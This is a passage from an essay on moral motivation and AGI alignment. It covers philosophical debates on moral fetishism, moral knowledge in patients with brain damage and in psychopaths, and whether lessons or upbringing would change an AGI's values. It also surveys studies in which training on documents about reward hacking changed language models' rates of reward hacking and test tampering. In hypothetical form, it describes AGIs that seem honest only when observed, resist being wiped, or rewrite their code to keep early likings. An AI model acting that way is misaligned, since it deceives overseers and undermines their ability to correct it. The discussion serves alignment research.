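Smith also thinks that a desire for rightness would distance people from what morality is about. But in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) recalls that he himself argued with Philip Pettit in 1990 that desires usually work in the background. Someone who wants to help people in need thinks about the person in need, not about their own desire. Svavarsdóttir similarly says that the desire to be moral can work without making people think "it's the right thing to do" while they act. This only partly fits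 the additive model. The voter need not think about her liking for rightness, but the concept of rightness must be at least slightly active in her thought to contribute any valence.

Lillehammer goes further and describes cases in which a desire to do right makes people better. A woman who has temporarily grown tired of her husband meets someone charming at a party. She judges that an affair would be wrong because of her husband's feelings, but at that moment she doesn't care about them. Only her standing desire to do right keeps her faithful. In another case, a father learns that his son is a murderer, who will be executed if the father tells the police and go free if he doesn't. He judges that he ought to tell them, and does. Lillehammer sees no reason why a good father should also have to want his son's death for its own sake.

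Some philosophers add that a desire to do what is right helps people who are unsure of their values, because it gives them a motive to find out whether they care about the right things. Someone who cares directly only about, say, loyalty and family has little motive to question those values.

Zhang (2021) strengthens Smith's charge, arguing that people are moral fetishists even if the desire for rightness is only part of what moves them. This would make the ordinary husband a fetishist because rightness adds 1.8 to his 8.1, although he would save his wife without it. The woman at the party would also be a fetishist, because of the one motive that kept her from hurting her husband. Smith's original charge is more convincing because the man in his example has no direct concern for his wife.

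Wallace accepts most of Svavarsdóttir's reply but thinks that a different charge of fetishism still applies. He argues that if some people just happen to want to be moral, as others happen to like clams or the colour azure, nothing has shown that morality deserves their concern. Wallace believes that moral facts are reasons to act, and that rational people are moved by what they accept as reasons. Byrnes's theory can't show that morality deserves concern, because it explains a liking for goodness by innate drives and learning, just as it explains a liking for sweets. If Patrick came to believe that moral facts are reasons, Wallace would call his indifference irrational, but the belief would still not move Patrick unless it brought to mind something with valence.

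According to Lillehammer, Smith's own view also leads to a kind of fetishism. If rational people are always moved by their moral judgements, then someone who came to believe that morality required drowning disabled babies would be irrational not to feel motivated to do it. A strong liking for "the right thing to do" carries the same danger, because it can motivate someone persuaded by a bad moral argument as effectively as someone persuaded by a good one. Direct affection for babies would protect against the bad argument, since it could outweigh the motivation from the abstract concept.

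### People who know what is right but do not do it

If moral belief and motivation are separate, an injury might damage one and spare the other. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, Roskies (2003) argues that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, can impair moral motivation while sparing moral belief. People with this damage score normally on many tests of intelligence and reasoning. They also reason normally about moral questions and give the same answers as other people, but often fail to act on them. In one group of six such patients, IQ ranged from 84 to 143, but all six had severely diminished empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

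Roskies argues that these patients disprove any strong form of internalism. She thinks Smith's version, which covers only practically rational people, may avoid this result by being trivially true. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, then practically rational people want to do it by definition.

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine object that the patients may lack moral concepts, may use moral words only in the inverted-commas sense, or may have some moral motivation after all. Michael Cholbi agrees with Roskies that the patients have moral concepts and lack moral motivation, but he doubts that they hold moral beliefs. He suggests they may only be reasoning from suppositions.

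Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replies that suppositions aren't enough to explain the patients' answers. A patient could accept that if enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them, without having a view on either. But to answer "Is it wrong to sell human beings?", the patient must also accept that enslaving people is wrong. This is a good reply to Cholbi, who agrees that the patients do not use moral words in inverted commas. It is less effective against Kennett and Fine, because someone could answer correctly just by knowing what most people think. Roskies also cites a 1991 study by Saver and Damasio to argue that the patients seem able to tell moral rules from mere conventions. If so, they probably have not lost their moral concepts.

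Roskies proposes that people need this part of the brain to acquire moral concepts, but not to keep or use them. Damage to it in adulthood breaks the connection through which moral thoughts normally produce emotion and motivation. She compares the patients to people with hippocampal damage, who can't form new memories of facts and events but still remember much from before their injury. Her proposal would also explain why people injured early in life fail to learn moral concepts properly. They may become violent, which is unusual in people injured as adults. Researchers disagree about whether the adults are still restrained by their moral judgements or are acting out of habit.

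Like Byrnes's theory, the proposal holds that moral belief can survive without its usual effect on motivation. But part of the evidence that the patients lack this motivation is that their skin does not show the usual response to emotionally charged stimuli. Byrnes separates bodily predictions from valence, so in his theory a person could lack the skin response and still find a thought appealing or unappealing. The patients also make poor decisions outside morality, which suggests a more general problem with using knowledge to guide choices. In 2007 Roskies herself called the evidence inconclusive because researchers had not yet done the best-designed tests.

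Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) asked psychopaths, healthy people and offenders who were not psychopaths to judge moral dilemmas in which harming someone would lead to a greater overall benefit. Each group found the harm less acceptable if it required physical contact, and the psychopaths' pattern of judgements across the dilemmas was the same as the others'. The researchers concluded, in the words of their title, that *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*.

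Earlier work by James Blair had suggested that psychopaths lack some of this understanding. In the task he used, which *Psychopaths and blame* describes, children as young as three usually say that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong even then. The psychopaths in Blair's small sample tended to say that every kind of bad behaviour was wrong whatever an authority said. Because they may have been trying to make a good impression, Aharoni and colleagues in 2012 gave 109 imprisoned offenders a version that made them choose which acts were moral wrongs and which only broke conventions. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance, although some parts of the score did.

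A person may be able to sort the acts correctly just by knowing what society calls wrong. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews an experiment that asked some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their personal standards and in their understanding of society's standards. Most of the differences appear modest. A meta-analysis cited in *Rational, emotional, or both?* found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements, and *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a difference in what people would choose to do but not in what they judged to be right.

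Standard dilemmas may understate how much psychopaths' moral judgements differ from other people's, because people can answer them by reasoning about abstract principles. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* makes this argument and reports that psychopathic traits affect some judgements about causing distress. The evidence as a whole suggests that psychopaths can know a good deal about morality but have little of the usual motivation. It does not show whether they fail to value "the right thing to do", fail to care directly about a victim's pain, or both.

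### A person's own values and what others call good

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that people know a great deal about goodness that they don't value (*Human Values ≠ Goodness*, 2025). He suggests that people can find out what they value by imagining things and noticing which ones fill them with longing, a feeling he calls "yumminess". For him these include a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of how minds work. He uses "Goodness" for the messages people spread about what others should value. As a child he learned from parents, teachers and books that it was good to share, to obey rules and not to pick his nose.

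Wentworth says that telling people what to value often fails to change their feelings. Many societies have told gay men that they should not be attracted to men. The attraction usually remains, and the men may feel ashamed or anxious about it. But Wentworth also warns against ignoring Goodness altogether. Someone who breaks rules whenever it suits them may lose the trust of people they need, and so get less of what they value.

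In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Byrnes objected that people absorb some social norms so thoroughly that they become real desires. He described a 12-year-old girl who rolls her eyes when her parents call kindness a virtue. She also loves crop tops with giant sweatpants because older teenagers and celebrities wear them, and she would be insulted if someone said she was only copying them. Both ideas came from other people, but she has come to want only the fashion. Wentworth agreed that such a taste is part of a person's values once it produces longing on its own. If the girl only wants others to like her, then she values being liked rather than the clothes themselves.

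Another commenter thinks it is important to help sick friends, but mostly finds it annoying to buy groceries and drive them to a sick friend. By Wentworth's test, this person might not really value helping. In the additive model, "helping a sick friend" or "the right thing to do" may have enough positive valence to outweigh the chore, even if the person feels no noticeable longing to make the trip.

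Wentworth and David Lorell have also proposed that people learn about their own values much the same way they learn about the world, using reward as evidence. Suppose a woman tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them, so she concludes that she values them. She then learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers her estimate of how much she values them. When someone tells her that they are healthy, she raises it again because she already values health, although the news itself gives her no reward. On reflection, she decides that her disgust came from an inborn aversion to insects and is weak evidence about her values, so she partly overrides it.

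The last step is ordinary reasoning from evidence. Suppose she is initially 30% confident that eating escamoles goes against her values and, independently, 40% confident that she has an inborn aversion to insects. Either would certainly cause disgust, and nothing else would. The probability of disgust is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58, so feeling it raises her confidence that eating them goes against her values from 30% to 0.3/0.58, or about 52%. If she then becomes certain that she has the aversion, it fully explains the disgust, and her confidence returns to 30%.

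In Byrnes's theory, a conclusion about one's own values is still a belief. The woman would need some further motivation to eat the escamoles, such as a liking for "acting on my real values", which would connect belief with action just as the voter's liking for "the right thing to do" does. The two accounts largely agree on the news about health, since both rely on something she already values.

Some readers questioned whether people have true values to learn about. One asked how two people could settle whether a pleasure reveals their true values or distorts them, if their rewards are their only evidence. Wentworth compares values to an apple in a computer-generated video. The apple isn't real, but viewers can still learn things about it, and if half the screen suddenly turns blue, they will blame the television, not the apple. He accepts that people with similar rewards may reach different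 conclusions about their values because they start with different assumptions.

A commenter on *Human Values ≠ Goodness* tested Wentworth's distinction with the case of a sadist who enjoys torturing animals, though his parents and everyone else have taught him that it is wrong. If his values are what he longs for, and Goodness is only what others have told him, he seems to have no reason to stop unless stopping will get him more of what he wants. Wentworth replied that the sadist might want to keep friends who hate cruelty. He also accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, they should do it by their own values. The commenter thought that many people would reject this conclusion, and that Wentworth should be less confident.

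The lesson could restrain the sadist in a different way if "wrong" has strong negative valence for him. Suppose that in the thought of torturing an animal, pleasure has a weight of 0.6 and a valence of 5, and "the wrong thing to do" has a weight of 0.4 and a valence of −v. The total is 3 − 0.4v, so he refrains if v is greater than 7.5, even when no friend will ever find out. If v is only 2, the total is +2.2, and he may hurt the animal unless he fears being caught.

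### What "the right thing" refers to

The sadist holds back only as long as he believes cruelty is wrong, so it matters what could change his mind. Suppose he moves to a town where everyone thinks torturing animals is fine. If by "wrong" he means "what people around here disapprove of", he has no reason to hold back there. If he means something a whole town can be mistaken about, his neighbours' opinion is at most weak evidence that cruelty is acceptable.

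Children's answers about hitting suggest that even a three-year-old's idea of wrongness does not simply follow what the nearest authority says. But the children may rely on what most adults around them think, since nearly every adult they know tells them not to hit people. To test this, a researcher would have to ask the children about something their whole community accepts but that they have some independent reason to think cruel.

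Someone could also learn only how people use a moral word such as "wicked", which English speakers now sometimes use as praise. A person who avoided whatever others call "wicked" would start to avoid things like good parties, although nobody had changed their mind about right and wrong. An AGI with a strong liking for things called "good" might make a similar mistake, so designers who gave it such a liking would need to know which concept they had picked.

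In his 1994 book, Smith proposed a more demanding meaning, on which the right act is the one that people would want themselves to want if they were fully rational, and fully rational people would all agree about it. He now thinks his original argument for this leads to a dead end, although he still defends a related theory and a necessary connection between moral judgement and motivation. He also now thinks that people's everyday moral concepts may vary more than he once assumed. If so, two voters could both strongly like "the right thing to do" and still aim at different things.

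Lillehammer points out another ambiguity in Smith's argument, between wanting to do what is right and wanting to do what one believes is right. The difference does not matter in the voting booth, because the voter can only go by her present beliefs. It would matter if someone offered her a pill that made her permanently certain that her cheapest option was always the right one. If she only wants to do what she believes is right, the pill is attractive, because she would never again have to choose between her conscience and her money. If she wants to do what is right, she has a reason to refuse the pill, because she can foresee that after taking it she would do wrong without noticing.

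## Explaining ethics to an AGI

A brain-like AGI could certainly understand lessons in ethics, since its world model would learn what people mean by "right" and "wrong" much as it learns chemistry. Some people hope that its designers could also make it good by reasoning with it, teaching it moral philosophy or bringing it up like a child, much as a friend's argument led the voter to change parties. This would work only if the lessons also changed what the AGI finds appealing.

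### The case for teaching and upbringing

One hope is that intelligence itself leads to good values. If Smith is right that fully rational people would all agree about what to want, an AGI that reasoned well enough might come to want the same things. If Wallace is right that rational people act on the reasons they accept, its teachers would only have to make the moral reasons clear. Byrnes (2026), in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, is doubtful because he sees no obvious link between intelligence and good goals even among humans. He contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether with the physicist William Shockley. Both were brilliant, but Noether was, as far as he can tell, a good person, and he despises Shockley. Two examples are weak evidence, but he would hesitate to extrapolate even a clear human pattern to a machine far outside the human range.

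Other writers hope that upbringing could give an AI good values. Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, imagines an AI with a loving mother, playmates and a place in a wider society, and argues that for a capable enough AI nurture "matters more than nature". *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself* argues that no formula for reward could capture human interests, and recommends an AGI "educated and reared much like a human child". In the interview *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik points out that parents already face a version of the alignment problem, because each generation of children is a set of new intelligences in a changed environment. Caregiving helps children acquire the right goals, and she thinks it could be a powerful metaphor for dealing with AI, though she adds that nobody is close to raising AIs as if they were human.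 Stinson, in *Raising an AI Teenager*, discusses a novella by Ted Chiang in which caretakers bring up digital creatures from birth to adolescence.

The strongest evidence for this hope comes from human cultures. Byrnes himself points out that people who grow up in very different societies and religions have systematically different ideas of a good life. Something in their upbringing must therefore have affected what they value.

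### A game for two speakers

Byrnes's theory explains how talk alone could do this. His main example is the argument over whether to support or oppose Israel, which Scott Alexander's *Ethnic Tension And Meaningless Arguments* (2014) describes as a two-player game played with a vague concept. One player links the concept to good deeds, admirable people and the listener's own group, while the other links it to crimes, bad people and groups the listener dislikes. The winner has an advantage in later arguments about facts, morals and policies, because the audience now wants to agree with whatever favours the concept.

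In Byrnes's terms, each remark makes the listener think of Israel and then of something they already like or dislike, so valence spreads to Israel just as Beth's dislike of the punch spread to Alice. *Valence & Normativity* adds that each player chooses cases that suit their side. The first picks cases where liking Israel leads to the same verdict as the listener's other likes, so the listener relies on that liking more. The second picks cases where it leads to the opposite verdict.

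Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concept's valence starts at 0, that "democracy" has a fixed valence of +8 and "atrocities" one of −9, and that each mention of either moves the concept's valence a tenth of the way toward that value. One mention of democracy raises it to 0.8, and one mention of atrocities then lowers it to about −0.2. If the speakers keep taking turns, it eventually moves between about −0.05 and −0.95. If the first speaker mentions democracy three times for every mention of atrocities, it eventually moves between about 3.1 and 4.4. The listener hears the same two facts in both cases, so the difference comes from how often each is repeated.

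Alexander likewise thinks that the exact connection between two ideas hardly matters. Shouting "global warming" and "communism" together several hundred times might have the same effect as making an argument. Attack advertisements work the same way when they show a politician's face over frightening music. He recalls an experiment in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his team hypnotised people to feel disgust at the word "often". The subjects then invented plausible reasons to oppose policies whose descriptions contained the word.

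Valence can also spread to the speaker. Suppose a listener likes both Israel and the linguist Noam Chomsky, then hears that Chomsky supports the Palestinians. Alexander expects the listener to like the Palestinians slightly more or Chomsky slightly less. Similarly, if a teacher told an AGI that its favourite project was wrong, the AGI might come to like the teacher less.

A speaker also has to know what the audience already likes. Alexander observed that campaigners usually linked global warming to the harm capitalism does to poor countries, which appealed only to the political left. He wrote a version for American conservatives that featured brave American scientists, brilliant entrepreneurs and pollution from Russia and China. Both versions leave open what anyone should do about the climate. If an AGI's likings resembled no human group's, its teachers would first have to find out what it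 liked.

### Changing a feeling or changing a fact

A lesson can also change only a factual belief, like the evidence about principle X. An AGI that dislikes the thought of people falling ill may stop using its factory's solvent as soon as it learns that the solvent is poisoning a river, and start again just as quickly if the report proves false. If the dislike had spread to the solvent itself, it should outlast the correction, like the voter's liking for her new party. To find out which change they had caused, the teachers could retract the report and see whether the AGI went back to using the solvent.

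Some arguments seem factual but persuade only by changing valence. People can agree on every measurement of Pluto and still dispute whether it is a planet, just as they can agree on every detail of an execution and still dispute whether capital punishment is murder. According to Alexander, they care about the second question because "murder" has very bad associations, which will spread to executions if they count as murder. But those associations come from other killings, which may differ from executions in the ways that matter. An AGI could also learn unwelcome lessons from such arguments. If someone persuaded it that wiping a computer counts as murder, it might resist engineers who needed to wipe one, although it had learned nothing new about computers.

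### What an argument needs to start from

In both players' remarks, valence comes from something the listener already likes or dislikes. An argument can pass it on but can't create it, which is why the claim about belt loops went nowhere. Suppose an AGI had only a drive for curiosity and a drive to increase a company's bank balance. It might enjoy moral philosophy, since curiosity rewards understanding, and write better essays on it than its teachers. On Byrnes's theory, it could still find nothing appealing in the conclusions. (Systems that learn by imitating text are a different case, because there the lesson itself is training data.)

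The AGI's teachers could argue from what it does like, for example by pointing out that poisoned customers stop buying. This might make it careful with customers, but only while that was profitable. If it found a way to poison people who would never trace the harm to the company, the argument would give it no reason to hold back.

*The technical alignment problem* describes the difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem. If an AGI already wanted to adopt its designers' goals, they could tell it what those goals were. But they would first have to write code that led it to want this, and no explanation can replace that code, because an AGI without that desire would have no motive to go along with what it was told.

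### Raising an AGI like a child

The same difficulty applies to upbringing. Byrnes notes that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with love and firm rules, and that these stories often end in terrible injuries. He also invites readers to try raising a rock in a loving family. *Two paths forward* quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Kindness is not sneezed into an AI by miraculous contagion from its programmers." A child who becomes kind in response to kind parents does so because evolution built that response. Yudkowsky thinks programmers would find it easier to make an AI that is always kind than one that is kind only if its parents were, so programmers who can't make the first kind of AI can't make the second either.

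Byrnes raised a related objection in a comment on *Nature < Nurture for AIs*. Viteri's imagined AI "has to" learn to play well with other children, but human children don't have to. Most learn because they want to play, and some never learn. A system also learns nothing from its environment until someone specifies how events become rewards or errors.

Viteri and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to. Viteri uses "nature" to mean things like transistors and the basic learning method, and he counts the training procedure, which could well include a reward function, as part of nurture. His scenario also assumes training that resembles a human childhood in every relevant way, and Byrnes would take that to include a child's social drives.

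With those drives in place, Byrnes thinks raising the AGI in a loving family would probably work. He agrees with a 2017 paper by Jilk and colleagues that researchers should first work out how human social instincts operate and build them into the AGI. But he doubts that a family would be necessary or practical. If the AGI ran 1,000 times as fast as a brain, it could live through 20 years of experience in about a week. If its upbringing included 5,000 hours of conversation with people at human speed, the conversation alone would take about 30 weeks, and a less careful developer could finish first. Several copies could save some of that time by talking to different people at once and pooling what they learned.

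He also suspects that educated Westerners overrate explicit teaching. He cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who reports that in most cultures adults rarely teach children directly, and do so mainly to control their behaviour. Children learn far more by watching. If an AGI with social drives learned the same way, the behaviour it saw might matter more than any explicit teaching about ethics.

The effects of even a good upbringing may wear off. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes argues that people gradually settle into whatever thoughts and habits best satisfy their own internal reward. Children learn to behave in ways that work well around their parents, then move to a distant city and find that other ways suit them better. An AGI that kept learning after its release would do the same, so he suggests assuming by default that its childhood will not matter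 in the long run. However, he adds that an AGI might take irreversible actions, or rewrite its own code to preserve its early likings, long before they faded.

### Where moral reflection leads

If an AGI did have social drives and wanted to do right, its designers might leave it to work out the rest by reflection. *Valence & Normativity* describes what happens when a well-meaning person reflects this way. Some of their thoughts are about the matter itself, such as a child in pain. Others are about how to think, such as "I should trust my gut", or about themselves, such as what their friends would say if they could read the person's mind. Each thought has a valence, and when these valences conflict, the person keeps thinking. Meanwhile, learning changes both what they believe and what they like.

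Byrnes contrasts moral reflection with mathematics, where the axioms determine what a person can prove, whatever order they work in. In moral reflection, once someone comes to like a way of thinking, they judge the next argument differently, so the result may depend on the path they took.

In an invented example, an AGI's liking for "follow the argument wherever it leads" starts at 0. A lesson about an argument that exposed a cruel prejudice would raise it by 4, and a lesson about a clever argument that led people to commit an atrocity would lower it by 4. But the AGI gives half weight to any lesson that conflicts with its current liking. If it hears about the prejudice first, its liking rises to 4 and then falls to 2. If it hears about the atrocity first, its liking falls to −4 and then rises to −2. The same two lessons leave the AGI either trusting moral arguments or distrusting them, depending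 on which came first.

Reflection could also go in circles or lead different people to different conclusions. Nearly everyone has the same kinds of innate drive, but Byrnes thinks their relative strengths vary a lot. Some people feel compassion more strongly than others, or care more about being admired, and such feelings conflict in many moral questions. An AGI's drives might differ from any person's by much more. He also worries, with low confidence, about proposals for humanity to settle its values through a long period of reflection, because the outcome might depend on rules of debate that nobody could show to be correct.

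Byrnes thinks that if there is a moral truth that does not depend on human drives, this process would reach it only by a happy coincidence. A believer in such a truth could reply that good reasoning finds it, and that people who go round in circles are reasoning badly. The believer would then have to explain how the truth influences a process that valence drives at every step. Even if that can be explained, an AGI would still need to find good moral reasoning appealing enough to keep doing it.

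### How an AGI might resist an unwelcome argument

Motivated reasoning might keep an AGI from ever considering an argument fairly. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines the term to mean that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach. This is compatible with Byrnes's separation of belief from valence, as he explains in *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), the third part of his *Valence series*. People can't simply decide what to believe, but valence influences where they look for evidence. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for news of violent socialists and read the first 50 stories, and their world model will form the belief from those stories.

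Valence also affects which possibilities people explore. Someone who wants to open a coconut keeps the open coconut in mind while trying ways to get there, and its appeal keeps them going. An engineer looking for reasons a new design might fail has to keep the failure in mind, which makes every step unpleasant. Companies therefore often give this task to a separate team that wants to find faults.

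An AGI with a favourite project would be in the engineer's position if someone argued that the project was wrong. Suppose that, when it considers examining the argument, it gives a weight of 0.5 each to "my project is a mistake", which has a valence of −6, and "finding out the truth", which has a valence of t. The total is 0.5t − 3, so the AGI will examine the argument only if t is greater than 6. If t is lower, it may put the argument aside or look only for its flaws. Seth Herd (2026), in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, points out that such bias compounds because it acts at several stages of thought. If it multiplied the odds of the preferred answer by 1.5 at each of five stages, it would multiply them by about 7.6 overall.

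People may change their view of what is right to protect their opinion of themselves. Alexander describes a study in which researchers gave participants random scores for how likely they were to be faithful to a partner. Those with low scores then rated faithfulness as less important, and those with high scores rated it as more important. If an AGI had a self-image to protect, a teacher who kept calling it dishonest might similarly make it value honesty less.

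The halo effect gives an agent another way to avoid a conclusion. People's general impression of something, good or bad, tends to influence their answers to specific questions about it. Byrnes thinks this happens partly because the brain uses valence as one of the features for sorting things into concepts. An AGI that liked "ethics" but disliked one of its demands could decide that the demand wasn't really ethical and go on sincerely praising ethics, as people do with religion.

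In a 2000 study by Finucane and colleagues, people tended to rate technologies as either safe and useful or dangerous and useless. Reading that a technology was very beneficial also tended to make them think it less risky. Byrnes accepts these results but suggests that some participants took a question about benefits to mean "is this good overall?" If so, the study shows less about how feelings distort beliefs than it seems to.

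Some evolutionary psychologists think natural selection gave humans these biases because people who believe their own self-serving claims are more persuasive. If that were the full explanation, engineers could leave the biases out of an AGI. Byrnes thinks it is probably part of the explanation, but he expects any practical AGI to have some bias of this kind, because an AGI that can choose what to study, as a good scientist must, can also choose to avoid unwelcome evidence.

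He also expects a clever AGI to learn habits that correct for the problem. People rarely deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. Moral mistakes are harder to correct this way, because an AGI that wrongly concluded that fish feel nothing might never suffer any consequences.

### When people do change

Arguments sometimes change what people care about. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes mentions people who regard bees as uninteresting automatons but begin to care about them after reading a blog post or noticing that their friends and idols care. He adds that people can also stop caring. These are everyday observations, not experimental results.

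On his theory, the blog post works because the reader already has social drives that respond to others' feelings, and the post leads them to think of bees as having feelings. Trust in the writer probably helps, since the same words from someone the reader despises might make them like bees less. Repetition also helps if each thought changes valence only slightly, but it isn't always necessary, since a single statement about someone's immorality can reverse an automatic opinion of that person.

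Nobody has tested these conditions separately. Nearly everyone who has changed through argument had ordinary social drives, so their cases can't show that argument would fail without those drives. The nearest human evidence comes from psychopaths, but they still have many human drives, and an AGI might have none.

### Telling persuasion from reported agreement

If teachers praise an AGI for good answers, it may learn only to give good answers. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Alexander retells a story from psychologists about a child whose parents punish it for stealing. The child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing", but a few people, such as sociopaths, learn only the second. Byrnes similarly expects an AGI to learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because how honest it seems helps to predict the other person's immediate reaction. An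 ethics exam would therefore be a poor test of an AGI's values.

A better test would measure how much money the AGI gives up to spare animals when it expects nobody to find out. Engineers could make two copies of it, teach one that animal suffering matters, and give the other lessons of equal length on an unrelated subject. Each copy would then run a simulated factory that could save money by using a process that kills fish painfully. The lessons should not mention fish or factories, so that the AGI can't just repeat an approved answer. In some trials it would expect its supervisor to learn about the fish, and in others it would expect nobody to. The engineers would raise the savings from the cheaper process until the AGI chose it.

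Suppose the saving has a weight of 0.5, the suffering of the fish 0.3 and the supervisor's disapproval 0.2, and that something neutral replaces the disapproval when nobody will know. The table gives the valence that the saving must exceed for each kind of AGI to choose the cheaper process.

| AGI | Valence of fish suffering | Valence of disapproval | Saving needed if the supervisor will know | Saving needed if nobody will know |
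|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmoved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only reports agreement | 0 | −9 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Persuaded | −8 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Persuaded and wants approval | −8 | −9 | 8.4 | 4.8 |

All the AGIs except the first might say that fish suffering matters. For a saving worth 3, those three would also spare the fish if the supervisor was going to find out. The persuaded AGIs differ from the one that reports agreement only in the last column. The copy with the unrelated lessons would show whether the AGI already disliked fish suffering. Even a persuaded AGI would choose the cheaper process for a saving worth 6 if nobody would know, so a single bad choice wouldn't prove that its agreement was insincere. The engineers should also repeat the test some months later, in case the new dislike has faded.

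The test works only if the AGI believes that nobody will know, and a capable AGI might suspect that any such situation was a test. Engineers could also read a brain-like AGI's valence guess directly while it thought about dying fish and not about its supervisor, if they could find the right thought in its world model. Byrnes hopes that simulated trials and inspection of an AGI's internal workings will provide some evidence of safety, but doubts that they would be enough unless engineers also understood how its drives and experience produced its values.

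## Language models trained on text about good conduct

Lessons in ethics could teach a brain-like AGI a great deal without changing what it finds appealing. But training a language model on text about good conduct can change how it behaves, even if nobody rewards it for behaving well, and developers now train models on such text for this purpose.

### How a prediction becomes an action

A language model is a network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the network processes huge amounts of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of one. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

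L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that really came next and p is the probability the model gave it. To produce text, a computer picks a token according to the same probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose a language model is continuing a story from the words "The AI found a flaw in the test, so it", and assigns a probability of 0.3 to "reported" and 0.7 to "exploited" (these numbers are invented). Training on many stories about honest AIs raises the probability of "reported" to 0.8, which lowers the loss on that word from about 1.2 to 0.2. If engineers then let the model play the AI and connect its output to a real computer, it will report the flaw about 80% of the time, provided that what it learned from stories carries over to real tasks. The same weights predict the AI's conduct and produce it, so learning to predict honest conduct can make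 the model disposed to act honestly.

A pretrained language model imitates human text by outputting what it has learned to predict, which requires no desire to imitate. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and argues that brains have nothing like it. When a person hears someone speak, their brain learns to predict sounds. To say the same words, it has to send commands to the mouth, and there is no simple way to convert predicted sounds into those commands. People do imitate each other, but on Byrnes's account they do it because they want to, consciously or not. They are more likely to try skateboarding if someone they admire takes it up, and less likely if someone they despise does.

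Byrnes also imagines a person with no social drives who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream. This person learns that people who queue get ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds, but will join the queue only if they already like ice cream. Most people have social drives, so they would also come to feel slightly better or worse about queuing, depending on what they thought of Ahmed. If the theory of active inference were right, brains would be more like language models, because people would act by making their predictions come true. But even then, the predictions that move a person's legs would be about their own legs, so expecting Ahmed to step forward wouldn't make an onlooker step forward.

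Byrnes estimates that about 99% of the explanation for a language model's competent behaviour is that people would write something similar in similar circumstances. To illustrate, he guesses that an untrained network might produce a difficult mathematical proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained one with probability 0.1%, and one that has also had extensive reward training with probability 30%. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten between the first and last figures, or about 95%. If that is about right, later training mostly selects among behaviours the model has already learned from text.

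### Documents that only describe behaviour

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether descriptions of reward hacking alone could change a model's behaviour (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers used a model to write two large sets of documents, one describing a fictional world in which Claude often reward hacks and the other a world in which it never does. Neither set contained examples of a model reward hacking.

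Training on the first set raised the largest model's rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while training on the second set instead lowered it to 3.5%. The rate for Haiku, a separate model, started at 4.1% and rose to 7.2% with the first set or fell to 2.9% with the second. One model size did not respond to the first set, and another did not respond to the second.

The reasons the documents gave for good conduct also affected what the models learned. Some documents in the second set claimed that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. The largest model trained on this set hacked less, but the share of its written reasoning that was about seeking reward rose from 0.5% to 2.2%. It had also learned a motive that could later lead it to behave worse.

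Hu and colleagues then gave the Haiku models further training that was more realistic, either on example conversations or with rewards for being helpful, honest and harmless. This removed almost all the increase in the worst behaviours, deception and tampering with the tests that graded the model's code. Milder effects sometimes survived. The model trained on the second set still hacked less after reward training, but not after training on conversations. In another experiment, models trained on the first set had almost stopped seeking reward after further training, but when the researchers put them in a simple environment that rewarded hacking, they began to seek reward much more than other models. The documents could therefore affect what a model learned later, even when its current behaviour looked normal.

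Effects were much larger when the documents were part of pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and tested them on multiple-choice questions about what an AI should do in a tempting situation. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI from the training data reduced this to 31%. Adding stories, articles and other documents about AIs that behave well, as about 1% of the data, reduced it to 9%. On a second set of questions, for which nobody had written matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. After further training, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents.

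OpenAI trained a larger model on some of the same documents, with less success. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions. In conversations, documents about well-behaved AIs and documents about badly behaved ones both tended to improve the model. The researchers suggest this may be because both sets made the subject of alignment more prominent. Neither set made a clear difference on average in tasks where the model had to act, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating. The researchers used only 340 million tokens of these documents, which may have been too few, but their results show that a good score on questions resembling the training stories is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

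### Explanations and demonstrations

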